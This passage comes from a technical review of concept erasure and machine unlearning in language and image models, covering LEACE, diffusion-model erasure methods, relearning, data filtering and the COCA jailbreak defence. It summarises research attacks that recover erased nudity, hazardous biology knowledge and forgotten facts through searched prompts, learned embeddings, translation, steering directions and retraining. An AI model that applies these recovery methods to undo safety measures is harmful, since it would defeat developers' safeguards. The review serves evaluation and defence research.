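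**Exact reconstruction.** A new classifier identified professions from reconstructed BERT vectors 80.1% of the time, compared with 80.5% for the originals. When the decoder received the same gender for everybody, the figure was still 80.0%. The reconstruction is therefore good for practical purposes. A further theorem shows that if a small change in X always means a small change in U, then a small reconstruction error means that little of U is lost. No similar theorem covers how much of the concept leaks when independence is only approximate.

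The 80.0% also suggests that the probes may have missed information. A vector decoded with a fixed gender depends only on the code, so the code must contain at least as much information about profession as the vector does. Yet a probe on the code itself got only 72.3% at the researchers' main setting. If both figures describe the same trained autoencoder, that probe missed information about profession that the code contained, and the gender probe could have missed information about gender in the same way. Training a new gender probe on the fixed-gender reconstructions would be an easy check.

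The researchers tested for full independence on two sets of tweets after erasing race from their representations. They computed HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, on held-out examples, then recomputed it after each of 500 shuffles of the race labels. They rejected independence if the value for the real labels was higher than about 95% of the shuffled values. They repeated this on 20 separate subsamples. Even if the representations were independent of race, the test would reject independence in about one of the 20 by chance.

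| Failures out of 20 | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention task, original vectors | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mention task, code | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Sentiment task, original vectors | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sentiment task, code | 0 | 4 | 10 |

So the code isn't independent of race. The dependence is weak, with HSIC at least 67 times lower than before, but anyone with more data can detect it. Other probes also detected race on the mention task, where guessing scores about 50%. A four-layer neural network identified it 52.9% of the time, and a nearest-neighbour method 57.3%.

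**Independent content.** U is never observed, so nobody can test this premise directly, and for most meanings of "content" it is false. For example, a biography's vector should preserve profession, which correlates with gender. The premise can still hold for some other choice of U. Suppose X consists of a person's height and gender, and let U be their height percentile among people of the same gender. U is then independent of gender, and together they determine height exactly, so every condition of the theorem is met. But the code would no longer give anyone's height, and a man and a woman of the same height would get different codes.

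Simai and colleagues acknowledge that independence between U and Z is idealised, and they simulate what happens without it. They generated data from three hidden variables and made the concept depend increasingly on the first. A neural probe on the code performed at chance throughout. As the dependence grew, the code lost more of the first variable but kept the other two. This is about the best possible result, because removing the concept also requires removing the information it shares with other variables. However, the simulation had only three hidden variables and 6,000 training examples, and the researchers knew which variable was entangled with the concept.

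### Can anyone find the right eraser?

*LEACE* (2023) conjectures that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering the concept Z is intractable without damaging the representation X, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. Its argument is that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and that X could in the worst case contain Z in encrypted form.

Suppose, for example, that X includes 2,000 random bits and someone has secretly chosen 1,000 of them. Z is 1 if an odd number of the chosen bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. A tenth of the Z labels are then flipped at random. Anyone who knows which bits were chosen can predict Z 90% of the time. Finding those bits from examples is called learning parity with noise, which cryptographers assume to be infeasible at this size. Every trained probe would therefore do no better than guessing, and HSIC would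 be indistinguishable from zero on any realistic sample.

A nearly harmless eraser exists in this case. Deleting any one of the chosen bits makes all the others exactly independent of Z and loses only one bit, as the information bound suggests. But a developer who doesn't know the secret can't tell which bit to delete, and must delete at least 1,001 bits to be safe. The conjecture is about whether anyone can find an eraser that keeps as much information as the bound allows.

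If Z can't be decoded from X without a key, its presence hardly matters when the vectors go to a customer who has no key. It may matter more inside the model, because the later layers were trained together with the layers that produce X and could have learned to decode Z. *LEACE* leaves open whether a network trained under a linear erasure constraint would learn to get around the constraint by encoding the concept nonlinearly.

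The newer theorems do not refute the conjecture, because each assumes that the hard part is already solved. A perfect erasure function needs the full distribution of X, which is close to the exception that the conjecture allows. In the 2,000-bit example, a table of that distribution would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ rows. The autoencoder's theorem starts from a code that is already independent of Z, and Simai and colleagues say that training is not guaranteed to reach one. Obliviator reduces an estimate of HSIC, but in this example that estimate would be near zero from the start.

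The experiments make the conjecture less of a concern in practice. Gender in BERT's vectors is evidently not encrypted, since simple probes detect it almost perfectly, and the autoencoder removed most of what those probes could detect while lowering profession accuracy by six to eight points. Ordinary training may rarely produce anything like a cipher. But the conjecture concerns the worst case, and it doesn't define "nondestructively" or "in detail", so a handful of good results can't refute it. To refute it, someone would need a method that works from samples alone, with a proof that it finds a nearly independent and nearly lossless code for a broad class of distributions, including ones designed to hide the concept.

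## Recovery through searched prompts and further training

Equal class averages and full independence are both properties of a population of inputs, so both can fail when someone chooses which inputs to send. Suppose someone sends only the inputs whose erased points have x₂ = 1 (Z = 0) and x₂ = 3 (Z = 1), out of the four erased points. The linear predictor (x₂ − 1)/2 then has zero squared error, compared with 0.25 for the best constant guess. If they instead send only the inputs that give −1 and 3, the averages differ by 4, twice the gap that the eraser removed.

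### What holds for every input

An affine eraser does fix something for every input, however unusual. In the example, the first number is zero whatever text produced the vector. LEACE fixes the output of the least-squares predictor of Z. If w stands for that predictor's weights, multiplying the LEACE formula by w gives

w·r(x) = w·x − w·(x − E[X]) = w·E[X],

which does not depend on x. No prompt can make the old predictor respond again. Zero covariance, which protects against newly trained predictors, holds only on average.

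Even an output that is independent of Z over a full set of inputs can reveal Z on a subset of them. The sign of x₂ is independent of Z across all four points, but someone who sends only the inputs at 1 (Z = 0) and −3 (Z = 1) can read Z from the sign. No useful eraser can hide Z for every choice of inputs. It would have to give the same output for any input with Z = 0 and any input with Z = 1, since someone could send just those two. Every input would then have the same output, which would carry no information about the input.

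This matters least for a label such as gender, because a person who picks a biography usually knows the gender of its subject. It matters more when later layers use the label, since a job applicant could keep rewording a CV until a hiring tool's response changes, and most when the person wants something only the model can supply, such as a picture or a dangerous fact. Few methods for removing knowledge have a theorem that covers prompts chosen by a user, so the evidence comes from attempts to recover the knowledge.

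### How developers erase a concept from an image generator

Text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and remove it over about 50 steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise to remove, once with the prompt and once without it. The difference between the two predictions, called guidance, pushes the picture towards the prompt. The network receives the prompt as a list of vectors through cross-attention layers.

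Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), by Gandikota and colleagues, fine-tunes the network so that naming the concept pushes the picture away from it. The ESD-x version changes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u changes the wider network. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training because it solves an equation for new cross-attention matrices, which map the concept's text vector to a replacement and leave a list of other vectors roughly unchanged.

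An edit like UCE's does not control the layer's output for vectors that are not on the list. Suppose a layer turns three numbers (a, b, c) into two, (a + c, b). "Church" is (1, 0, 0) and comes out as (1, 0), while "building" is (0, 1, 0) and comes out as (0, 1). The developer changes the layer to (c, a + b), so that both words come out as (0, 1). But the vector (0, 0, 1), which no word produces, still comes out as (1, 0), which was the output for "church" before the edit.

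### Reworded text, searched text and learned vectors

Tests of these methods differ mainly in the access they require. Rewording a prompt requires only the ability to submit one. An automated search for text that recovers the concept uses either the edited model's weights or a separate model. A third kind of test learns a new input vector, called an embedding, from example pictures instead of using words for the concept. This requires an interface that accepts vectors, and usually the weights too.

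Some edited models still produce the removed concept from ordinary prompts. *BARRIER* (Miksa, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 4,703 prompts from a collection designed to test for inappropriate pictures. A nudity detector flagged pictures from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 a total of 743 times, compared with 182 times after UCE, 123 after ESD-u, and 111 after MACE, another weight-editing method.

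They also compared methods for removing nudity under stronger tests. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that produced nudity:

| | Plain prompts | Text search with the edited model | Text search without it | Learned embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.73 | 90.27 | 90.52 | 94.73 |
| UCE | 20.00 | 70.52 | 35.78 | 70.52 |
| ESD | 3.15 | 43.15 | 35.79 | 86.31 |
| MACE | 6.31 | 41.93 | 5.26 | 66.31 |
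| RECE | 4.21 | 53.08 | 9.47 | 46.31 |
| BARRIER | 3.15 | 37.89 | 16.84 | 13.68 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.05 | 3.40 | 0.00 | 66.31 |
| STEREO | 1.05 | 4.21 | 2.10 | 4.21 |

RECE repeats UCE's kind of edit against vectors that still bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn trains the model against hostile text, and it almost completely blocked both text searches. Learned embeddings are not text, so they fall outside that training, and they succeeded 66.31% of the time, as often as against MACE, which has no such training. They succeeded only 4.21% of the time against STEREO, but Miksa and colleagues took their test set-up from STEREO's own paper and describe STEREO as optimised directly against these attacks. Almost all the percentages are multiples of 1/95, which suggests that 1.05% means one picture out of 95 and that the difference between 1.05% and 4.21% would be three pictures.

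BARRIER guarantees a limit on how much an edit disturbs the vectors it should preserve. It places boxes around those vectors and bounds how far a layer's output can move for any input inside them. For example, if one weight changes by 0.1 and the box runs from 2 to 4, the output moves by between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the bound holds for every vector in the box, it also holds for inputs that someone has deliberately chosen from it. Miksa and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover whether the model has lost the target concept.

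*M-ErasureBench* (2025) shows the importance of access most clearly. Weng, Liao and colleagues used three methods to erase ten everyday classes, such as airplane and dog, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of the methods, Receler, trains against hostile prompts. A separate detector then checked each picture for the erased class.

| Percentage of pictures showing the class | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
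| Plain prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Searched text | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Starting from a converted picture, no prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Searched text did no better than plain prompts against Receler, but embeddings learned on the edited model did much better. An embedding learned without the edited model was far less effective, so keeping the weights private helps, but it is not a complete defence. When the researchers added slight noise to the example pictures before learning the embedding on the original model, the class appeared in 74.0% of ESD's pictures and 54.2% of UCE's.

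The high figures in the last row of the table are weaker evidence than they appear. In this test, a tool converts an existing picture, such as one of an airplane, into the noise from which the edited model would regenerate it. Image editors use this conversion because it preserves the original picture. The model could therefore reproduce the airplane even if it no longer represented the concept.

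Weng and colleagues also propose a defence that finds the part of an unfinished picture where the concept is forming and overwrites it with noise. It lowered the figures in the last row to 35.1% for ESD, 54.4% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. Anyone who holds the weights can leave this defence out, just as they can a filter.

### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways an edit could work. It could interfere with guidance, so that the prompt no longer leads to the concept, which they call avoidance, or it could lower the probability that the model generates the concept even without a prompt, which they call destruction.

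Suppose a model can draw only three pictures. Without a prompt, it draws a church 1% of the time, a house 50% and a tree 49%. The prompt "church" multiplies these probabilities by 1,000, 1 and 0.01. After rescaling to add up to 100%, the probability of a church is 95%. Avoidance would change the multipliers, perhaps setting all three to 1. The model would then draw a church 1% of the time, but any other input with a large multiplier for churches would make them common again. Destruction would set the 1% to zero, which no multiplier could raise. The prompt "church" would then produce a house 99% of the time, because a house is the closest remaining picture to a church.

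Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. Besides learned embeddings, they gave the edited model a picture that the original model had started, with 10 of the 50 steps complete, and let it finish. They also added extra noise at every step, so that the picture could wander further from its usual path. These are the percentages of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept, from the preprint of the paper:

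| | Plain prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

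Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy to make them more likely, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Both behave more like destruction, while UCE and ESD behave more like avoidance. STEREO again resisted learned embeddings but was less resistant when the model had to finish a picture, a task it had not trained against.

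The replacement pictures support the same conclusion. As the researchers strengthened the edit, gradient ascent and the task vector tended to produce one consistent alternative, like the house in the example, while ESD produced varied pictures, closer to what the model generates without a prompt.

The resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. The classifier recognised these concepts in 52.2% of pictures after gradient ascent, compared with 75.0% after UCE. Part of the resistance may therefore be general damage, which reduces the model's ability to generate any concept, including the erased one.

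Recovery is also ambiguous evidence that a model retained a concept. Researchers developed learned embeddings to let users add their own objects to a model from a few pictures, without retraining it. A model that had never learned about churches could therefore be made to produce one from walls, windows and towers by using a learned embedding. Like the tests that use decoders on language models, these tests lack a control model trained without the concept.

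The noise test has a different problem, because Lu and colleagues ran it at seven noise levels and kept the picture that best matched the concept. A model that draws the concept 4.4% of the time has a 27% chance of drawing it at least once in seven independent attempts, so UCE's 21.9% may reflect only the extra attempts. ESD-u's 27.7% is more informative, since seven attempts at 1.0% each would have only about a 7% chance of producing the concept.

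The published version adds a test in which a small classifier steers each step towards the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this test revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other tests. But the classifier has learned to recognise the concept, so it may supply some of what appears. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The gap between UCE's 4.4% and 71.2% is good evidence that testing with a plain prompt greatly overstates how much UCE removes, even if some of the recovered detail comes from the embedding.

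### Bringing facts back by emphasising words in a question

Researchers can run a similar test on language models with ordinary text. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) first identified a question's key words by deleting one token at a time and recording how much the average log-probability of the answer's tokens fell. The key words are the tokens whose deletion caused the largest drops.

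One question in Zhang and colleagues' news data asks what pay rise nurses in Scotland accepted. The model answered 6.5% before unlearning and 7% afterwards, and its answer no longer depended on words such as "rise" and "Scotland". Across the news questions, the key words stayed largely the same about 69% of the time when models still answered correctly after unlearning, and 35% of the time when they now answered wrongly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning works by disrupting the model's focus on key words. But the key words may have changed simply because the answer did, so the comparison does not establish the cause.

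The recovery experiment is more direct. For questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning, the researchers added a short instruction to concentrate on some of the key words. They changed nothing else and always took the model's most likely next token. They compared this with drawing several random answers to the original question:

| Forgotten answers recovered | Random answers, average | Key words, average | Key words, range over six unlearning methods |
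|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 50.3% | 9.5–83.3% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% | 14.3–50.0% |
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 31.3% | 54.4% | 39.6–65.2% |

The paper gives 51.2% for news, but its six results average 50.3%. The lowest recovery on news and books came after RMU.

An ordinary user could not run this test as designed, because the researchers used the model from before unlearning to find the key words. They also tried several subsets of key words for each question. If one success counts as recovery, luck could explain much of the WMDP result, because each question has four options and three independent random guesses include the right one 58% of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the news and book results, because those questions have no listed options.

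### Other languages and a direction that undoes unlearning

A user can also change the language of a question. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU questions about invented authors into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They trained a model on all the authors in one language, made it unlearn two of them in the same or another language, and repeated this with five choices of authors. A separate language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

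A Qwen model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on English questions. Unlearning them in English lowered the score by 90 points, but unlearning them in German lowered it by only 17, and in Chinese by 7. So if a developer unlearns a translation of the material, users may still be able to recover most of the original by asking in the original language. The effect was larger in the other direction. When a model had learned the facts in Turkish, unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points, although the model had answered only 11% of the English questions correctly.

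A model can score poorly in a language even when questions in that language reach the facts it has learned. Before any unlearning, Xiang and colleagues asked the English-trained model questions in German, and it scored 61 points higher when told to answer in English than when answering in German. After unlearning, the model's internal vectors for a question stayed similar in the early and middle layers and changed mainly in the later ones. This suggests that unlearning affected how the model expresses an answer more than how it finds one.

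To test this, the researchers looked for a single direction at each layer that represents "having unlearned something":

1. They took the model from before unlearning and made a copy unlearn a different set of authors.
2. They gave both models the same English questions about those authors and averaged the difference between their internal vectors.
3. They subtracted a multiple of this difference, at three consecutive layers, from the vectors of the model that had unlearned the original authors.

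A direction derived from English restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, another language model. The same direction also recovered some answers in the other four languages, while random directions of the same size had much less effect.

This is stronger evidence that facts survive unlearning than most of the decoder results, because the direction came from questions about other authors and could not have supplied the answers. It is less impressive as an attack because it requires access to the internal vectors and to the model from before unlearning, and anyone who has that model can ask it the questions directly. The researchers also used the forgotten questions to choose the size of the subtraction, so their figures are an upper limit on recovery.

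In the main experiments, unlearning trained the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know", and one would expect a single direction to switch off this kind of refusal. But the researchers saw the same pattern after gradient ascent and NPO, neither of which trains the model to give a particular refusal.

### Retraining an image generator

People who hold the weights can go further and train the edited model again. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, did this to Stable Diffusion after ESD or UCE had removed ten kinds of object, such as churches and parachutes. One form of retraining used a few pictures of the object. The other reversed ESD's training objective, so that naming the object once again pushed the picture towards it. A standard image classifier then checked the results:

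| Pictures showing the object | Original model | After erasure | Retrained on pictures | Retrained with ESD reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased by ESD | 74.88% | 0.48% | 46.98% | 76.68% |
| Erased by UCE | 74.88% | 11.24% | 58.25% | 48.80% |

The averages hide failures of both erasure and recovery. UCE had hardly removed golf balls, which still appeared 68.5% of the time, and retraining on pictures lowered this to 15%. Liu and Zhang timed retraining only for cassette players, where it took four to six minutes on one consumer graphics card. This is a poor guide to how long a full recovery takes, because even the original model drew a recognisable cassette player only 6.75% of the time.

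They conclude that the concepts were dormant rather than gone, but neither kind of retraining cleanly separates dormant knowledge from new knowledge. The picture-based method was designed to teach a model an object it has never seen from a few pictures. Recovery alone cannot explain the method's results on painting styles, where the average similarity to the style's description rose from 0.093 after ESD to 0.666, three times the original model's 0.219.

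The paper's formulas don't make clear whether the training targets for the reversed objective came from the edited model or the original one. If they came from the original, the retraining may only have copied the concept back from it. Either way, the results show that someone with the weights can restore an erased object with few resources.

### Sentence templates and forgotten names

Relearning experiments on language models face the same ambiguity when the new training data contain the forgotten facts. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, avoid it by training on data that leave the answers out. They made a Llama-2 model unlearn ten of TOFU's invented authors and then tested whether it could give the full name of an author from a birthplace and birth date. Before each test, they trained the model further on one of two sets:

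- other questions about the same authors, such as where a named author was born
- questions with the same wording as the test, but about different authors

They measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from 1. For example, "cat" and "cart" have a similarity of 0.75. The questions about different authors averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, while those about the same authors averaged 0.23.

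After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors recovered none of the forgotten names, even though the questions contained the authors' names. Training on questions about different authors recovered forgotten names within a few steps, and after another unlearning method, SCRUB, it recovered all of them. The questions about different authors did not contain a name such as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, and a model would be very unlikely to produce it by chance, so the name must still have been in the weights.

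Yoon and colleagues trace this to the repetitive form of the answers, most of which begin with a phrase such as "The full name of the author is". They found that unlearning suppresses this phrase more than the name that follows. The probability of the whole answer is the probability of the phrase times the probability of the name given the phrase. Suppose both start at 90%, and unlearning lowers the phrase to 0.1% and the name to 50%. The answer's probability is then 0.05%, so it seems to be gone. Training on other authors that restores the phrase to 90% raises the answer to 45%, without teaching the model anything about the forgotten author.

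Their remedy is to reword the questions in the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The name is then the only thing the answers have in common, so unlearning has to target it directly. After 50 steps of unlearning on the reworded questions, further training on the other authors recovered no names. The model also scored higher on the authors it should remember, averaging 0.31 instead of 0.16. However, the relearning questions still used the original wording, and training on many different wordings might recover some names.

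The evidence that wording matters more than topic is strong for TOFU and weaker elsewhere. On Harry Potter trivia, training on placeholder Latin restored about as much suppressed knowledge as training on descriptions of Harry Potter. The researchers attribute this to similar wording, because the two training sets had similarity scores of 0.18 and 0.19. But placeholder Latin shares no sentence structure with English trivia, so its score of 0.18 probably reflects only the overlap between any two strings of letters. A simpler explanation is that almost any further training can weaken this kind of suppression.

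### Editing the vectors of individual words

Most unlearning methods for language models change the middle of the network and leave the token embedding table unchanged. This table holds each token's initial vector, and the vector for "Hogwarts" may carry much of what the model associates with the word. Suslik and colleagues suspected that these vectors make relearning easy, and designed a method called EMBER to edit them.

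EMBER approximates each token's vector as a sum of features, each shared by only a small set of tokens. It selects features that occur mainly in tokens from texts about the target topic, uses a language model to check that they fit the topic, and subtracts them from the vectors. For example, if the vector for "Harry" were twice a wizardry feature plus three times a first-name feature, EMBER would keep only the first-name part. After such an edit, a Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry but could not identify the main character of Harry Potter. EMBER changed at most 174 tokens per topic, about 0.14% of the vocabulary.

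To test relearning, the researchers trained each edited model on a few paragraphs about the removed topic and then asked it multiple-choice questions. These are the results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over 18 topics. Guessing would score 25%, and the unedited model scored 84%.

| | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% |
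| CRISP | 37% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% |

CRISP trains the model to suppress internal features that respond to the topic, while SNMF removes such features directly from the weights. The paper's headline comparison, between the 35% in the last row and the 70% to 76% for RMU and CRISP, changes two things at once, so the RMU rows isolate EMBER's contribution better. RMU starts at almost the same accuracy with and without EMBER, but EMBER lowers what relearning restores from 70% to 47%.

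The direction of the edit matters as well as the choice of tokens. EMBER alone lowered the Llama model's accuracy to 46%, while random noise of the same size in the same token vectors lowered it only to 77%.

EMBER may also make new facts harder to learn, because a model with a damaged vector for "Hogwarts" has to relearn what the word refers to. The comparison again doesn't include a model that never knew the topic. Suslik and colleagues point out that the edits cover only English tokens, so a question in another language could bypass them. They also note that in models that use one embedding table for both input and output, such as Gemma, EMBER edits only the input copy, so someone with the weights could restore it from the output copy.

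### Leaving the material out of the training data

Data filtering removes the unwanted texts before training, so the model has nothing to suppress. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of a pretraining dataset and trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on the rest. When they then tried to teach the models the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of the methods they tested that are applied after training. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

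Unlearned models recover knowledge much faster than filtered ones. Yoon and colleagues brought back forgotten names with only a few steps of training on text that did not contain the answers. The tasks and models differ, so the two results do not give an exact ratio, but they fit the idea that relearning is fast when the knowledge is still in the weights and slow when the model has to acquire it. Most of the recovery experiments lack a filtered model as a control.

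Unlike unlearning, filtering requires the developer to decide what to exclude before training, and it cannot be applied to an existing model without retraining. A filter can also miss relevant texts, and a model may infer some of the missing knowledge from the remaining data, as with the pictures of Spiderman.

Filtering also doesn't control what appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information provided there, for example by a search tool.

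## Which guarantee answers which safety problem

A developer can aim for full independence, linear guardedness or output suppression. There is a logically valid argument that each is enough, but the premises of each argument hold only for some systems.

### If the representations are clean, is the output clean?

The argument for erasure has three premises:

1. A model's output depends on its input only through its representations.
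2. The erased representations are statistically independent of the concept.
3. Later layers cannot add information about the concept, by the data-processing inequality.

It follows that the output is independent of the concept. *LEACE* argues further that a model whose output is independent of a concept can't be using that concept, because causal dependence is a special kind of statistical dependence.

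*LEACE* concludes that a model can't use a concept if no probe in some family can detect it and that family is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear guardedness does not meet the second condition for a model with nonlinear layers, because linear probes are not expressive enough.

The first premise is true only of all the representations taken together. A language model computes a vector for every token at every layer, and later layers combine vectors from different tokens. Suppose every text has two tokens, and the model represents each by one number:

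| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Z = 0 | −1 | 1 |

If a developer pools the vectors from both positions, half of them are 1 and half are −1 in each class. The pooled vectors are fully independent of Z, so an eraser fitted to them removes nothing. But the sign of the first token alone reveals Z. Fitting a separate eraser for each position would fix this example. It would not help if the two tokens had the same sign when Z = 1 and opposite signs when Z = 0, because each token would then be independent of Z by itself.

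A concept can also bypass each layer. In models such as LLaMA, a layer reads a normalised copy of the running vector and adds its result to the original. The scrubbing algorithm in *LEACE* edits the whole vector, but in the paper's language-model experiments the eraser sits just after the normalisation and edits only the copy. The original still carries the concept past the layer, and on to the final output unless another eraser removes it there.

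Making a representation independent of a concept also doesn't guarantee that the model isn't using the concept, because the concept's effects can cancel out across groups. Suppose equal numbers of female surgeons, male surgeons, female nurses and male nurses apply for jobs. An eraser reduces each application to one bit, which is 1 for female surgeons and male nurses and 0 for everyone else. Half of the women and half of the men have a 1, so the bit is independent of gender. Yet a tool that hires everyone with a 1 hires only women as surgeons and only men as nurses. To rule this out, the bit would also have to be independent of gender among applicants for the same job, and the developer would have to know in advance which groupings matter.

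Full independence is also hard to build into a running model. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original vector, so it may not fit the model's next layer. Their method keeps the number of dimensions the same, but it searches for each vector's nearest neighbours in every round, which would be slow if done for every token at every layer.

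### Do networks store concepts linearly?

The second argument is that networks store concepts along a few directions, so linear erasure, which removes those directions, leaves nothing of the concept for later layers to use. *LEACE* suggests more cautiously that nonlinear methods may not be necessary for deep networks, because interpretability research often finds features in linear subspaces.

"Stored linearly" can mean that a linear probe can read the concept along some direction, or that the concept is found nowhere else. The argument depends on the second meaning, but most of the evidence supports only the first. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measured both in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*. They estimated a subspace for a concept on one set of data. They then trained linear probes on a second set, one using only what lay inside the subspace and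 another using only what lay outside it, and tested both probes on a third.

In BERT's vectors for biographies, a probe could read gender as accurately from the direction used by logistic regression, or from the one LEACE removes, as from the whole vector. But a lot of gender information remained outside the logistic regression direction, while almost none remained outside LEACE's. Finding a direction that reveals a concept therefore does not show that it is the only one that does.

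Results also differ between concepts. In HuBERT, a speech model, Naowarat and colleagues found subspaces that contained almost all the linearly readable information about speech sounds and little about who was speaking. None of the methods they tried found a subspace that still contained the information about speaker identity when tested on new speakers. The result for speech sounds applies only to linear probes.

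The next layer is nonlinear, so even a single neuron can make an erased concept detectable by a linear probe again. On the four erased points, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₂ − 2) outputs 0 for both inputs with Z = 0, and outputs 0 and 1 for the two inputs with Z = 1. The class averages, which were equal before this neuron, are now 0 and 0.5.

The best evidence for the argument comes from sycophancy. After LEACE and the deletion of two more directions, a nonlinear probe could no longer detect sycophancy in 12 of 13 language models, so nearly everything the probe could find lay along about three directions. Gender and safety were still detectable after the same edits, so a developer has to test each concept separately.

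Information left after erasure may be harmless if the model never uses it. A new probe can learn to read the remaining traces, but the model's later layers are fixed and cannot learn to. Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing it and checking whether the output changes. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (2023) applies the same idea to a subspace that indicates whether a question is answerable. But a change in the output does not show that the model uses nothing outside the subspace, and most layers of the speech recognition model described earlier made gender linearly readable again without any retraining. If the developer continues training with the eraser in place, the later layers are no longer fixed and can learn to use the traces too.

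### Training a model to store harmfulness linearly

If a network does not store a concept linearly, perhaps a developer can train it to do so. *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called concept concentration (COCA). The paper claims that COCA gathers harmfulness into a linear subspace, where linear erasure can remove it.

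The method changes the training data. GPT-4o rewrites each example so that the response first reasons about the request, lists the concepts involved, checks whether any are unsafe and only then refuses or answers. The researchers fine-tuned models on 10,000 illegal requests and 60,000 helpful ones, using LoFiT or ReFT, which insert learned corrections into a model's internal vectors. They then measured how often six kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, produced an unsafe answer. These are the results for LLaMA-3.1-8B:

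| | Six jailbreaks, average | Jailbreaks written as code | Maths and coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT, ordinary responses | 44.9% | 77.0% | 43.6% |
| LoFiT, COCA responses | 10.4% | 36.0% | 44.3% |
| LoFiT, another reasoning format (SRG) | 17.1% | 54.0% | not given |
| ReFT, ordinary responses | 44.3% | 83.0% | 43.3% |
| ReFT, COCA responses | 22.4% | 48.0% | 43.5% |
| Affine concept editing, no training | 9.3% | 10.5% | 7.3% |

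COCA clearly reduces jailbreak success without lowering the maths and coding score. But the theory does not support erasure as the explanation, and the experiments don't test whether it is.

The theory starts with an impossibility theorem that is false. It states that any eraser that makes the representation fully independent of the concept, and whose output is not constant, must change the representation more than replacing every vector with the overall average would. On the four original points, replacing every vector with the average, (0, 0), gives a mean squared change of 6. An eraser that outputs (0, 2) when x₂ is positive and (0, −2) when it is negative is also independent of Z, and its mean squared change is 2. The proof wrongly assumes that an output independent of Z is constant within each class. Here the output takes two values in each class, depending on the sign of x₂.

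The second result, on concentration, is that after training, the representation's covariance with harmfulness lies along the weights of a harmfulness classifier. But for a yes-or-no concept, this covariance is a single direction in any model, trained or not. The four original points already have the property, since their covariance with Z is (0.5, 0) and, by symmetry, the classifier's weights also lie along the first axis. Yet x₂ still determines Z. The derivation also approximates the sigmoid by a straight line and assumes that the representation varies equally in every direction.

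Yang and colleagues report how often attacks succeed, but not what a new probe can recover after erasure. They tested affine concept editing, the method in their comparison closest to a linear eraser, but only on the model without COCA training. A direct test would be to apply LEACE to the same layer with and without that training, then compare how well new nonlinear probes detect harmful requests.

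The results suggest that the trained model still represents harmfulness. If its output were independent of harmfulness, it would refuse harmful and harmless requests equally often. After COCA training, a Qwen model refused 21.2% of a set of safe prompts but gave unsafe answers to only 16.8% of the jailbreaks. Information about harmfulness must have reached the output, as it must in any model that refuses harmful requests selectively. The template's step for erasing unsafe concepts is, despite its name, an instruction to refuse.

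A simpler explanation is that the model benefits from reasoning about a request before answering. SRG, which also trains on written reasoning, achieved about four fifths of COCA's reduction with LoFiT. When Yang and colleagues replaced the specific concepts in the training data with one general phrase, such as "violation of ethical guidelines", every kind of jailbreak succeeded more often. If the benefit came from concentrating harmfulness along one direction, the general phrase should have worked about as well.

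### Is it enough to control the output?

The argument for suppression makes no claim about representations. It says that:

1. A model can cause harm only through its outputs.
2. No input available to a user brings the harmful output back.
3. Nobody outside the developer's control can change the model.

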